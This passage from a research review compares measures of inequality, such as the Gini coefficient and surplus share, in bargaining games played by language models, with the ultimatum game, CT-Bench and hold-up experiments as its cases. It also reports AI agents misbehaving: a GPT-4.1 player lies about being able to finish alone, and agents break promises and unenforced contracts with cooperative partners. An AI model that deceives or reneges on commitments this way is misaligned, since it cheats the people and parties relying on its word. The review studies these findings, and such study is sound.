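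The experiment does not completely isolate the difficulty of thinking ahead. The shorter games gave the players visibly unequal no-deal payoffs of 5, 5 and 90%, while the three-round games gave everyone zero. People may find an equal split more natural when they all start in the same position. Most of the change at Caltech came between two rounds and three, when the no-deal payoffs also changed. The results from Irvine are better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because the share of equal proposals rose from 14% to 51% between one round and two, when the no-deal payoffs stayed the same.

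### Language models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig had six language models play both roles in the ultimatum game. The amount to divide ranged from $10 to $10,000. Each model played either for itself or as an adviser to a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. They posed each combination 50 times. As a responder, the model stated the lowest share it would accept.

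| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort models' behaviour into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the logical *Star Trek* character, the model plays roughly as theory predicts. In "human mode", it shares fairly evenly and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", a proposer gives away considerably more than half. A model can switch between modes when the stakes or the players change.

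Llama 3.3's average offer of 44% is misleading for this reason. It is close to the human average, but the researchers estimate that in $10 games against another AI, its offers were around 92% when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a person, neither of which is much like what humans offer. The 92% offers come close to a winner-takes-all outcome in which the *responder* wins, so a count that doesn't record who won would group them with games where the proposer took everything.

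The amount at stake also affected offers, although theory predicts no effect. For four of the six models, the share offered fell by 5 to 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the amount. The share barely changed for GPT-5 mini and rose for Gemma.

The very generous offers have at least two possible explanations. Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training models to be helpful and polite may make them too generous. They also noticed that the models, in their written reasons, often described rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, advised a person with $10 to keep $1 and give away $9 to make acceptance likely. In the abstract of a revised version, they say that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

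But fear of rejection is a weak reason for such offers. By the calculation above, a proposer who knows nothing about the responder should offer half. To justify offering 90%, it would have to believe that most responders refuse anything much lower, yet Llama 3.3's own lowest acceptable share averaged 10%. Perhaps the models greatly overweight the risk of rejection, or the written reason has little to do with the choice. Araujo and Uhlig warn against treating these rationales as proof of how a model reached its offer.

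A proposer can also lose payoff by offering too little. Araujo and Uhlig compared each proposer's payoff with the most it could have got from a responder whose minimum acceptable offer was known. For an AI responder they used the model's stated minimum, and for a human they assumed 25%. When GPT-5 mini played for itself, it gave up about 8% of the attainable payoff against an AI and about 60% against a human. Its low offers suited a responder that would accept almost anything, but people would have rejected many of them.

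Most of these models are small, and several are old. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tests stronger ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, but with only ten games per condition. The researchers gave each proposer a belief, such as greed or selflessness. They expected a selfless proposer to keep at most 30%, but the models did not do so consistently. The pattern also differed between models, so a single rate for all language models would mean little.

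A model that plays a short game well can also play a longer one less well. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) added a turn to the ultimatum game, so that the second player made the offer that mattered and the first player made the final decision. GPT-4 played the ordinary version rationally but was not fully rational in the longer one. The model is now very old, so this result is a poor guide to current systems.

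### Language models and votes

No one seems to have published a test of the three-round game of Alice, Bob and Carol with language models as the players. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls research on how LLM agents form coalitions "conspicuously absent from the literature".

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, used a similar game, the Pirate Game, in which ten copies of a model divide 100 pieces of gold. The most senior pirate proposes a division, which stands if at least half the pirates, including the proposer, approve it. Otherwise the others throw the proposer overboard, and the next pirate makes a proposal. In theory, the first proposer keeps 96 pieces and gives one piece each to four others in exchange for their votes. That division would count as dictatorial under the 5% rule, and its Gini coefficient is 0.88,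 just below the ten-player maximum of 0.9. The 13 models tested scored between 57 and 88 out of 100, but these scores do not measure how often one pirate took nearly everything. Newer models have long since replaced all 13.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compares majority rule with unanimity. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. After initial bargaining, one representative chose a plan from a menu as the final offer, and all three voted. If the offer failed, each group got its no-deal payoff. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted and the menu contained exactly one plan that was better than no deal for all three. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule, once with the representatives' earlier messages displayed and once without.

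| Voting rule | Final offers | Passed | Passed and left a group worse off than no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| Unanimity | 24 | 2 | 0 |

Under majority rule, every deal that passed came at one group's expense. If Ali had applied a unanimity requirement to the same votes, all 15 deals would have failed. But unanimity did not lead the representatives to the plan that helped everyone. Although that plan was available every time, the proposer put it to a vote only twice.

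Ali then studied these missed agreements with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 60 simpler games under unanimity. The representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could first make a public request. One game had these payoffs, to which the Gini coefficients are an addition:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 0.04 |
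| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 0.16 |
| Alternative compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 0.04 |
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0.01 |

The proposer offered the plan that would give it 77 points. The requesting party would have fallen from 42 points to 33, so it voted no, and everyone got the no-deal payoff, which was 41 points for the proposer. The proposer did not anticipate this. Its best option among the plans that all three had reason to accept was the alternative compromise, which would have given it 57 points.

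A reader could not tell from either measure of inequality what went wrong here. None of the available plans is a winner-takes-all outcome, even though the offered plan would have left one group worse off than no deal. The Gini coefficient is lowest for the failed negotiation, although all three groups would have done better under either compromise.

The same thing happened in most of the other games. In all 60, the requesting party asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one in only 6. In a second run of each game, a copy of the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, and it offered a plan that benefited everyone in 31. That is a large improvement, but half the plans on each menu helped everyone, so a random choice would have done about as well. Ali points out that the proposer may simply have picked an option with a three beside it.

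The voters made no such errors. Across both runs, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party facing a loss vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. The good deals failed because the proposer never put them to a vote. One model played all three roles and could see every payoff, so these results are weak evidence of how often a mixed group of agents would miss a good deal.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* reports experiments in which requiring unanimity also hurt human groups, because first proposals failed more often and this led to costly delay. Those groups could bargain for another round, but Ali's representatives had only one final offer, so when it failed they lost everything they could have gained from a deal.

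## An experiment that reports both measures: contracts in the Colored Trails game

Wyse and colleagues counted winner-takes-all contracts and computed Gini coefficients in the same set of games. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, puts two copies of a language model on a small board where one or both may need chips that the other holds. In most versions, the players negotiate a contract before they move. The researchers recorded both what the players promised each other and their final scores, and found that lopsided promises mostly did not lead to lopsided results.

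### The board and the players

CT-Bench is a variant of Colored Trails, a board game that researchers have used since at least 2004 to study how agents negotiate and then act on their agreements. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes earlier versions in which programs played against people, including one with several rounds of bargaining and non-binding agreements.

The CT-Bench board is a four-by-four grid. Both players start in the same corner and try to reach the opposite one. These two corners are green, seven of the other squares are red, and seven are blue. Moving onto a square uses up one chip of its colour. One player, Red, starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and the other, Blue, starts with 14 blue chips and 2 green ones. Neither can move onto a square of the other's colour without the other's help.

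A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who uses its own chips for all six keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores 20 + 50 = 70. If both players take a six-move route, their combined score is 140 no matter whose chips they use, because a leftover chip is worth 5 points to either player.

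Wyse and colleagues generated all 3,432 possible colourings of the board, worked out which players could reach the goal alone on each, and chose 80 boards of three types:

| Type of board | Number | Who can reach the goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Both players |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Neither player |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Only Red |

The asymmetric boards are a test of bargaining power. Red can refuse every deal and still finish, while Blue scores nothing without Red's help.

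Six models played against copies of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Qwen models (Qwen-3-30B and Qwen-3-235B) and two LLaMA models (Scout and Maverick). The prompt called each player "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score" and told it to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. Wyse and colleagues chose this wording to discourage excessive generosity. They also gave each player the best route for itself and for its opponent, so that a model's score would depend less on its skill at finding routes.

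### Promises and contracts

In the main version of the game, a player promises to provide the chips for certain moves when its partner makes them, rather than handing the chips over in advance. When the partner is ready to make one of these moves, the first player chooses whether to honour the promise. Without a contract, players broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

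A player has most reason to break a promise when it no longer needs its partner. On some mutually dependent boards, both squares next to the goal are the same colour. If they are blue, Red needs a blue chip for its second-to-last move, while Blue may already have all the chips it needs to finish. Blue would then lose 5 points by supplying that chip and get nothing in return.

The three kinds of contract handle this problem differently. A coded tile contract lists squares and who supplies the chip for each, and the game's software enforces the transfers. A natural-language tile contract specifies the same things in ordinary text, so another model has to judge at each move whether the contract applies. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 mistakes among 1,155 moves that this judge approved, but checking approvals can't reveal moves it wrongly rejected.

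The third kind, the points contract from the previous section, supplies no chips. A player's promise of up to 20 points gives its partner a reason to help it reach the goal. If Red needs one more blue chip and has promised Blue 10 points for reaching the goal, Blue gives up 5 points by supplying the chip and gains 10 when Red finishes. On the squares next to the goal where one player had this kind of control, points contracts reduced the rate of broken promises from 30% to 21%.

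In one negotiation, two copies of GPT-4.1 worked out a coded tile contract on a mutually dependent board. Red offered two red chips for two blue ones, but assigned one of the red chips to a blue square. Blue pointed out the mistake. It also falsely claimed that it could reach the goal alone by a longer route, and demanded a green chip as well. Red accepted the claim and improved its offer. In the final contract, each player agreed to supply the chips for three of the other's moves. Each would supply chips for six moves, three of its own and three of its partner's, and finish with 70 points, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.

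### Final scores

The averages across all six models were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals. Joint reward is the two players' combined score, scaled so that 1 is the best possible.

| Contract | Joint reward | Gini coefficient | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 60% ± 4 |
| Points for finishing | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 62% ± 4 |
| Tiles, in code | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 79% ± 3 |
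| Tiles, in natural language | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 57% ± 4 |

Only the coded tile contracts made a clear difference. Points contracts left all three figures almost unchanged. Natural-language contracts were slightly worse than no contract, but the intervals overlap.

These Gini coefficients describe final scores. They can't describe the terms of a contract, because the games without contracts have one too.

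Nearly all of the inequality came from games that only one player finished. When both players finish by a direct route, they usually have similar scores, so G is near 0 and joint reward is near 1. When only one finishes, the scores are about 70 and 0, so G is 0.5 and joint reward is also about 0.5. Without contracts, both players finished in 60% of games, which accounts for 0.60 of the average joint reward of 0.77. The other 0.17 must come from games with a single finisher. Since each contributes about 0.5, they make up about 34% of all games. If G is 0.5 in those games and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.17, close to the reported 0.18.

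The same calculation works for individual models. For Qwen-3-30B, joint reward was 0.52 and both players finished in 26% of games, which implies one finisher in 52% and none in 22%. The predicted G is 0.26, and Wyse and colleagues report 0.26. (The match also suggests that they scored games in which nobody finished as perfectly equal.)

So the Gini coefficient in CT-Bench is approximately half the share of games in which only one player reached the goal. It reflects very little of how two successful players divided the points. With coded tile contracts, the estimated share of games with only one successful player falls from 34% to 20%, which explains most of the drop in the coefficient.

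The scores on asymmetric boards fit this account. Under coded tile contracts, the weaker player, Blue, scored 68% higher on average than without a contract, while the average score of the stronger player, Red, did not change significantly.

The average across models also hides large differences between them:

| Model | G, no contract | G, points | G, tiles in code | G, tiles in natural language |
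|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The improvement from coded tile contracts comes entirely from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had the highest G without a contract. The other three models barely changed. LLaMA Maverick already had a joint reward of 0.97 and a G of 0.05 with no contract.

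Maverick's low G may reflect generosity rather than good bargaining. Wyse and colleagues counted how often players who didn't need to trade accepted or proposed trades that brought them no benefit. Both LLaMA models did this far more than the others, even though they were told to be selfish. Giving chips away helps a player's partner finish, which lowers G. GPT-4o was similarly generous to copies of itself in the trading game of Qian and colleagues.

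### Why the wording of a contract mattered

Only the coded tile contracts helped, which is odd because the natural-language ones cover the same subject. The difference is largest on mutually dependent boards, where both players finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts.

Coded and natural-language contracts covered about the same number of squares, 2.6 per game or 1.3 for each player. But each player needed two chips from the other on these boards, so most pairs still had to arrange further help during play. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language contracts.

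Wyse and colleagues found that when models declined to trade, their written reasons cited the existing contract in 94% of cases under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones. The researchers conclude that a contract in ordinary language made the models too confident that they had already settled everything. The drop in trading was observed in the models' behaviour, so it doesn't depend on these written reasons. An evaluator who looked only at the contracts' terms would have missed the problem.

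Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players swap chips on the spot, so there are no promises to break. Coded tile contracts helped less in this version. They raised the share of games in which both players finished from 65% to 71%, compared with 60% to 79% in the main version, and lowered G only from 0.18 to 0.16. Much of the benefit in the main version therefore seems to come from replacing promises that a partner could break.

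### The terms of the contracts

Points contracts often had very unequal terms. On asymmetric boards, the winner-takes-all rate averaged 39% overall and was 74% for the two Qwen models. If the average weights all six models equally, the other four averaged about 22%.

Coded tile contracts looked much more even. On the same boards, 49% of them had both players paying for the same number of each other's squares.

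Wyse and colleagues use "Gini" for both promises and scores, which can mislead readers. They write that points contracts on asymmetric boards have the highest Gini values. They probably mean the points promised, because the remark comes in their discussion of how agents form contracts. By that measure, every winner-takes-all contract has a G of 0.5, even one that promises a single point.

The effect on final scores is far smaller. Suppose both players would finish with 70 points, but Blue has promised Red the maximum of 20. Red ends with 90 and Blue with 50, for a G of 0.14. If they fail to agree and Blue never reaches the goal, Red has 70 and Blue has 0, for a G of 0.5. Even the harshest contract the rules allow thus leaves final scores much more equal than no deal does, which is why points contracts could be winner-takes-all so often without raising the average G of the scores.

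An economist would also expect one-sided contracts on an asymmetric board. Red doesn't need Blue's help, so it has no reason to promise points for it, while Blue should be willing to promise points for the help it needs from Red. A selfish Red would promise nothing every time, and the contract would count as winner-takes-all however few points Blue promised. By that standard 39% is low, and it suggests that Red often promised points for help it didn't need.

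Conversely, the tile contracts that look even give Blue the entire benefit. If each player supplies the chips for two of the other's moves, Red ends with as many chips as it would have had by going alone, while Blue goes from 0 points to about 70. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red missed better deals because finding one means working out a contract and a new route together, and that the models defaulted to balanced agreements instead.

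### What moved the terms

Red always made the opening proposal. On asymmetric boards, this makes it hard to separate the advantage of speaking first from the advantage of not needing help. On the other boards, neither player has a stronger position by design, yet Red still got about 60% of the points under points contracts, which suggests that speaking first is an advantage. This evidence is weaker than it could be because two copies of the same model never played with Blue opening. Under coded tile contracts, the split stayed close to even, including on asymmetric boards.

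The points promised to Red also depended on what the players knew about each other. They could normally see each other's position, goal, chips and best route, but Wyse and colleagues hid these details from both players in some of GPT-4.1's games. On asymmetric boards, Red was promised an average of 12.9 net points (the points Blue promised to Red minus those Red promised to Blue) when both players could see these details and 5.1 when neither could. With full information, Red can tell how badly Blue needs help and ask for points accordingly.

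Because the researchers hid both players' details at once, the result doesn't show whose knowledge made the difference. Red may have asked for more because it could see that Blue was stuck, Blue may have conceded more because it could see that Red wasn't, or both. On mutually dependent boards, hiding the details raised the share of even splits from 70% to 75% in points contracts and from 70% to 95% in coded tile contracts, but neither change was statistically significant.

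Wyse and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5 mini, sort the players' bargaining into ten tactics, such as extreme opening demands, appeals to fairness and small step-by-step concessions. In one example of step-by-step concessions, a Haiku 4.5 player first asked for 18 points and moved in stages to a contract of 10 points against 13.

Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its contracts, compared with 39% for the other models. The LLaMA models argued in only 17.5% of theirs that the other player depended on them more, compared with 54% for the rest.

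Take-it-or-leave-it offers were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points for Red on asymmetric boards. Pressing the other player with a deadline was associated with a gain of 1.3 points on mutually dependent boards, but usually with a loss on asymmetric ones.

These figures don't show that the tactics caused the gains. The players chose their own tactics, and a Red player may issue an ultimatum mainly when Blue is in an especially weak position. Differences between models could also affect the gains. GPT-4.1 playing Red averaged 12.9 net points across all its contracts with full information, compared with 7.4 for ultimatums across the six models.

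### A controlled test of the final offer

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence on ultimatums because they decided in advance who would make the final offer. Their agents played a different game and ran on much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

A seller has a unit worth $10,000 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Before they settle the price, the seller can spend $8,000 to adapt the unit, which raises its value to the buyer to $22,000. Adapting increases the total gain from $10,000 to $14,000. But the seller can't recover the $8,000, so a buyer who sets the price afterwards can offer almost nothing and the seller still does better to accept. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the unit. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

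One remedy is an option contract, which gives the buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, here $15,000. It protects the seller only if the buyer can't let the option lapse and then make a lower offer. These were the typical outcomes in thousands of dollars, with Gini coefficients added:

| Rules | Did the seller adapt? | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, buyer makes the only offer | No | 0 to 1 | 9 to 10 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
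| Option, then the buyer may make a new offer | No | 0 to 1 | 9 to 10 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Option, no new offer possible | Yes | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| No contract, seller makes the only offer | Yes | 13 to 14 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The agent that made the only offer took nearly everything. Giving the right to make that offer to the seller instead of the buyer changed the winner, although the models and the unit stayed the same. The Gini coefficient, G, which ignores who won, is about the same in both cases.

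In the third row, ruling out a new offer made the total larger and the division equal, even though both agents were still trying to maximise their own profit. The exact equality depends on the option price; at $18,000, the seller would gain 10 and the buyer 4.

Yao and colleagues also asked 768 seller agents how they would respond to a low offer after paying for the adaptation, and all of them accepted. People resisted low offers more in a laboratory version of this game. Human sellers adapted in 41.5% of pairs without a contract and in 67.2% when the buyer had an option but could still make a new offer. The AI sellers almost never adapted in either case, even when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit.

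The agents in these games could not talk freely or make counteroffers, but the CT-Bench players could. That probably explains part of the gap between Red's modest gains from ultimatums and the near-total victories here. The newer models also seem to work out the best move from the rules more reliably.

### How far the results extend

CT-Bench has only two players, and except in a small set of games that paired GPT-4.1 with other models, both were copies of the same model. Most models played each board once under each kind of contract, so chance could affect the results. To measure this, Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on every board, for 1,600 games in total. Joint reward varied 2.2 times as much between boards as between repeated games on one board, and the ranking of the contract types did not change. But going from one run to five changed the share of games in which both players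 finished by 10 percentage points under natural-language contracts, compared with 3 points or less under coded ones. The small average disadvantage of natural-language contracts is therefore one of the less certain results.

All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Later papers cite the benchmark, but none seems to report results for newer models. If a model always got both players to the goal, the main source of inequality in the scores would disappear, so G would probably fall. The winner-takes-all rate could rise at the same time if Red learned to promise nothing for help it doesn't need. That is a guess, but the behaviour of the newer models in the hold-up game makes it plausible.

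Contracts have had a much larger effect in some other games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares ways of getting language-model agents to cooperate in four social dilemmas, where each player is tempted to act selfishly although all would gain from cooperation. On a normalised scale, the agents averaged 0.072 with no help and 0.801 when they could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. Points contracts in CT-Bench also rely on conditional payments, yet they raised joint reward only from 0.77 to 0.78. One likely reason is that players in CT-Bench must get the right chips to the right squares as well as want to cooperate. The much higher starting point also left less room for improvement.

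CT-Bench also enforces its contracts, while many real agreements have no enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) had a customer agent and a supplier agent negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, with nothing to force either side to comply. The agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games, even when the terms were easy to meet. Instructions or incentives against cheating brought this down to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less. A Gini coefficient computed from the terms of such a contract would describe a division that the agents often failed to carry out.

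## What is compared: contract terms, final payoffs or gains over no deal

To measure how unequal an agreement is, an evaluator can compare what the agents promise each other, what they end up with, or how much each gains over having no deal. The choice can change the result. In CT-Bench, two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated a contract that had completely one-sided terms but left them with nearly equal payoffs and gave most of the gain to the weaker side.

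### Eighteen points for one red chip

The board was asymmetric, so Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Red opened by asking for 20 points if Blue finished and offering nothing in return. Blue objected that 20 points was steep for a single red chip and suggested 5. Red came down to 18, Blue proposed 15, Red repeated 18, and Blue agreed. Wyse and colleagues present the result as a success for aggressive bargaining.

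The scores below assume that both players take six-move routes and that Red supplies one chip, as Blue's objection suggests. Red spends six chips on its own moves and one on Blue's, leaving 9 of its 16. Those are worth 45 points and finishing is worth 20, so Red has 65 points before the transfer and 83 after it. Blue spends five of its own chips and keeps 11, so it has 75 points before the transfer and 57 after it. With no deal, Red would score 70 and Blue 0.

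| What the evaluator compares | Red | Blue | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points promised to each player | 18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final scores without a deal | 70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final scores with the contract | 83 | 57 | 0.09 |
| Gains over no deal | 13 | 57 | 0.31 |

The terms are winner-takes-all in Red's favor, but the final scores are close to equal. The deal adds 70 points to the players' combined score, and Blue keeps 57 of them, or 81%. The terms are misleading because they include what Blue gives Red but not what Blue gets in return, which is a finish worth 75 points. Even if Red had received the maximum of 20 points, it would have gained only 15 of the 70.

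Players get these scores under the contract only if both finish, and GPT-4.1's players probably seldom got them. In the main version of the game, they accepted every points contract, but no game on an asymmetric board ended with both players above their no-deal scores, probably because Blue hardly ever finished. Across all 80 boards, both players reached the goal in 46% of GPT-4.1's games with points contracts. Half of the boards are independent or mutually dependent, and the average scores suggest that both players nearly always finished on those. If so, those boards account for almost all of the 46%. A points contract supplies no chips, so after agreeing on how many points Blue would give for help, the players still had to arrange that help. When they didn't, the scores were 70 and 0, the same as with no deal.

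### Equal terms that one side should refuse

In another negotiation, a GPT-4.1 player proposed what it called a fair contract, in which each player would give the other 10 points for finishing. The terms suited the board, which was mutually dependent, meaning that neither player could score without the other. If each supplied two chips, both would finish with 70 points instead of 0.

The same contract is a bad deal for Red on the asymmetric board. The two transfers of 10 points cancel, but Red also gives up a chip worth 5 points. Red ends with 65, less than the 70 it could have had alone, while Blue ends with 75. A selfish Red should refuse the contract, even though G is 0 for the terms and 0.04 for the final scores.

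Red gains only if the points it receives, minus the points it pays, exceed 5 for each chip it supplies. The models' offers did not always meet this condition. Wyse and colleagues publish a sample response in which a player that could reach the goal alone asked for 5 points and offered 2, and explained the difference as compensation for the risk of helping. The net payment of 3 points is less than the 5 points the player would lose by supplying even one chip.

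| Points to Red, points to Blue | G of terms | Final scores (Red, Blue) | G of final scores | Red's gain | Blue's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 0 | 0.50 | 83, 57 | 0.09 | 13 | 57 |
| 5, 2 | 0.21 | 68, 72 | 0.01 | −2 | 72 |
| 10, 10 | 0 | 65, 75 | 0.04 | −5 | 75 |

Of these three contracts, the one with the most lopsided terms is the only one that Red has a reason to sign.

The players on this board also can't have both equal final scores and equal gains. If both finish with 70, Blue has the whole gain and Red has none. For each to gain 35, Red would have to finish with 105 and Blue with 35, and the G of the final scores would be 0.25. An evaluator who aims for a low G in final scores will therefore mark down the agreement that splits the gain evenly. This conflict doesn't arise on mutually dependent boards, where both players would get 0 without a deal, so their final scores are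 the same as their gains.

### How often both players gained

Wyse and colleagues also measured how often both players scored more than they could have without interacting. They report this only for asymmetric boards. It can't happen on independent ones, because there the players can reach the highest possible total without each other. These are the averages across the six models, with 95% confidence intervals:

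| Contract | Main version | Version with immediate chip swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% ± 5 |
| Points for finishing | 10% ± 4 | 26% ± 6 |
| Tiles, in code | 6% ± 3 | 17% ± 5 |
| Tiles, in natural language | 9% ± 3 | 13% ± 4 |

In the main version, all three kinds of contract did better than no contract at making both players better off. Their intervals overlap (6–14%, 3–9% and 6–12%), so the results don't show which kind did this best, even though coded tile contracts clearly had the lowest Gini coefficient for final scores.

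One reason is that a player has to score strictly more than its no-deal score to count as gaining. Evenly balanced tile contracts typically leave Red with exactly 70, its no-deal score, so they are Pareto improvements but don't count as a gain for both players.

Both players gained in a fifth of the games with immediate swaps, even without a contract. In that version, Red can ask for two blue chips in return for one red chip and keep the extra chip, which is worth 5 points. In the main version, Blue can compensate Red only by spending its chips on some of Red's moves, so Red may have to change its route to cross blue squares in order to benefit. This probably explains much of the difference between the two versions.

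Points contracts had the highest average in both versions, although their terms were often the most unequal. Most of the differences are within the margin of error. Among the contract types, the only exception is in the version with swaps, where the interval for points contracts lies entirely above the one for natural-language contracts.

### The choice of zero

The final scores of 83 and 57 describe the same outcome as the gains of 13 and 57, but the two pairs are measured from different starting points. The Gini coefficient changes with the starting point, even when the evaluator moves it by the same amount for everyone.

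Suppose the experimenters gave each player 100 points for turning up. With the 18-point contract, the players would have 183 and 157, and G would fall from 0.09 to 0.04. Without a deal they would have 170 and 100, and G would fall from 0.50 to 0.13. Neither player's gain from the deal has changed. The difference between the payoffs is also the same as before, but the formula now divides it by a larger mean. In general, adding an amount *c* to every payoff changes G as follows:

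new G = old G × mean payoff / (mean payoff + *c*)

An evaluator can therefore make almost any division look equal by counting enough of what the agents already had. This is a practical problem when agents trade on behalf of people. If one person gains $10 and the other $30, G is 0.25. If the evaluator adds $1,000 of savings to each side, G falls to about 0.005.

*Measuring income inequality via percentile relativities* proves that three other measures of inequality, all based on percentiles, never rise and usually fall when everyone gets the same extra income. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* classes the Gini coefficient as a relative index and the Kolm–Pollak index as an absolute one. An absolute index depends on the gaps between payoffs, so it doesn't change when everyone gets the same extra amount. For two agents, the simplest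 absolute index is the gap between their payoffs, which is 26 points with or without the payment for turning up.

An absolute index still leaves open whether to compare final scores or gains. Red's no-deal score is 70 and Blue's is 0, so subtracting these scores changes the gap between the players from 26 points in final scores to 44 in gains.

An agent's gain over no deal is its payoff minus what it would have received without a deal, so a gain of zero means the deal left it no better or worse off. Fixed payments that the agent would receive either way cancel out. But the evaluator has to know the no-deal payoffs, and in a real market these may depend on offers that nobody made.

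### The choice of units

Suppose agent A gains 50 points from a deal and agent B gains 25, so G is 0.17. If A's scoring table gave half as many points for every outcome, A would gain 25 points and G would be 0, although the deal and A's preferences would be the same.

Whether this rescaling is legitimate depends on what the points represent. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses utilities that represent a person's choices, including choices between gambles. Suppose A's utility is 0 for no deal, 25 for deal X and 50 for deal Y. Then A is indifferent between X for certain and a coin toss between Y and no deal. Utilities of 0, 12.5 and 25 describe the same indifference. More generally, if *u* is a correct utility function for someone, so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

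Nash chose *b* so that each bargainer's utility is zero when they do not cooperate. He left *a* arbitrary, and it can differ between bargainers. The no-deal payoff therefore fixes the zero of each scale but not the size of its units. On this account of utility, we cannot tell from the agents' choices whether A's 50 is more than B's 25.

The Gini coefficient (G) of the gains depends on how each person's utility is scaled, as one of Nash's own examples shows. Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. In the swap that Nash's theory selects, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which have a total utility of 8 for him, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, which have a total utility of 20. He gains 12. Jack gives up goods with a utility of 4 for him and receives goods with a utility of 9, so he gains 5. The G of these gains is 0.21. Nash notes that the two utility scales are arbitrary,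 so Jack's numbers could all be 2.4 times as large. Jack would then also gain 12, and G would be 0 for the same exchange.

Bargaining theorists often require that a rule for choosing agreements not depend on arbitrary choices in how utility is measured. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* describes two such requirements. The chosen agreement must stay the same when only the zero point of an agent's utility scale changes, and also when only its units change. A rule that chose the agreement with the lowest Gini coefficient would fail both.

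Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, proved that any solution meeting four conditions must give the two players equal gains on some pair of utility scales. The theorem gives some support to comparing agents' gains, but an evaluator would still need to know which scales to use.

Evaluators can often justify the comparison more practically, because the game gives both agents a common unit. In CT-Bench, a leftover chip adds 5 points to either player's score, and a points contract transfers points between players one for one. It therefore makes sense to compare Blue's gain of 57 points with Red's gain of 13, as long as the claim is only about points.

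Money can stand in for utility in a price negotiation. Nash considered it a satisfactory approximation when each extra dollar is worth about the same to a person over the range at stake. If both bargainers use money as their unit, his solution gives them equal profits. But equal profits can still benefit them unequally, since $50 may matter much more to one person than to the other.

Comparing the two sides' payoffs is hardest to justify when a game's designer writes a separate scoring table for each side. In a job negotiation, the candidate might get 1,000 points for a preferred city and the recruiter 1,000 points for an early start date. Unless one side can transfer points to the other, the two amounts are equal only because the designer chose those numbers.

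### The surplus share in PieArena

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, measure each side from its own no-deal payoff. Their benchmark uses scenarios from business-school negotiation courses, with language models and trained students as the negotiators. They call each side's part of the surplus its "pie share":

surplus share of agent *i* = (uᵢ − bᵢ) / (sum of uⱼ − bⱼ over all agents)

Here u is an agent's payoff under the agreement and b is its no-deal payoff. For the 18-point contract, the formula gives Red 13/70 (19%) and Blue 57/70 (81%). A payment for turning up would not change these figures.

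The share is easy to interpret only when both agents gain. This is what the formula gives in other cases:

| Gains (A, B) | Total | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
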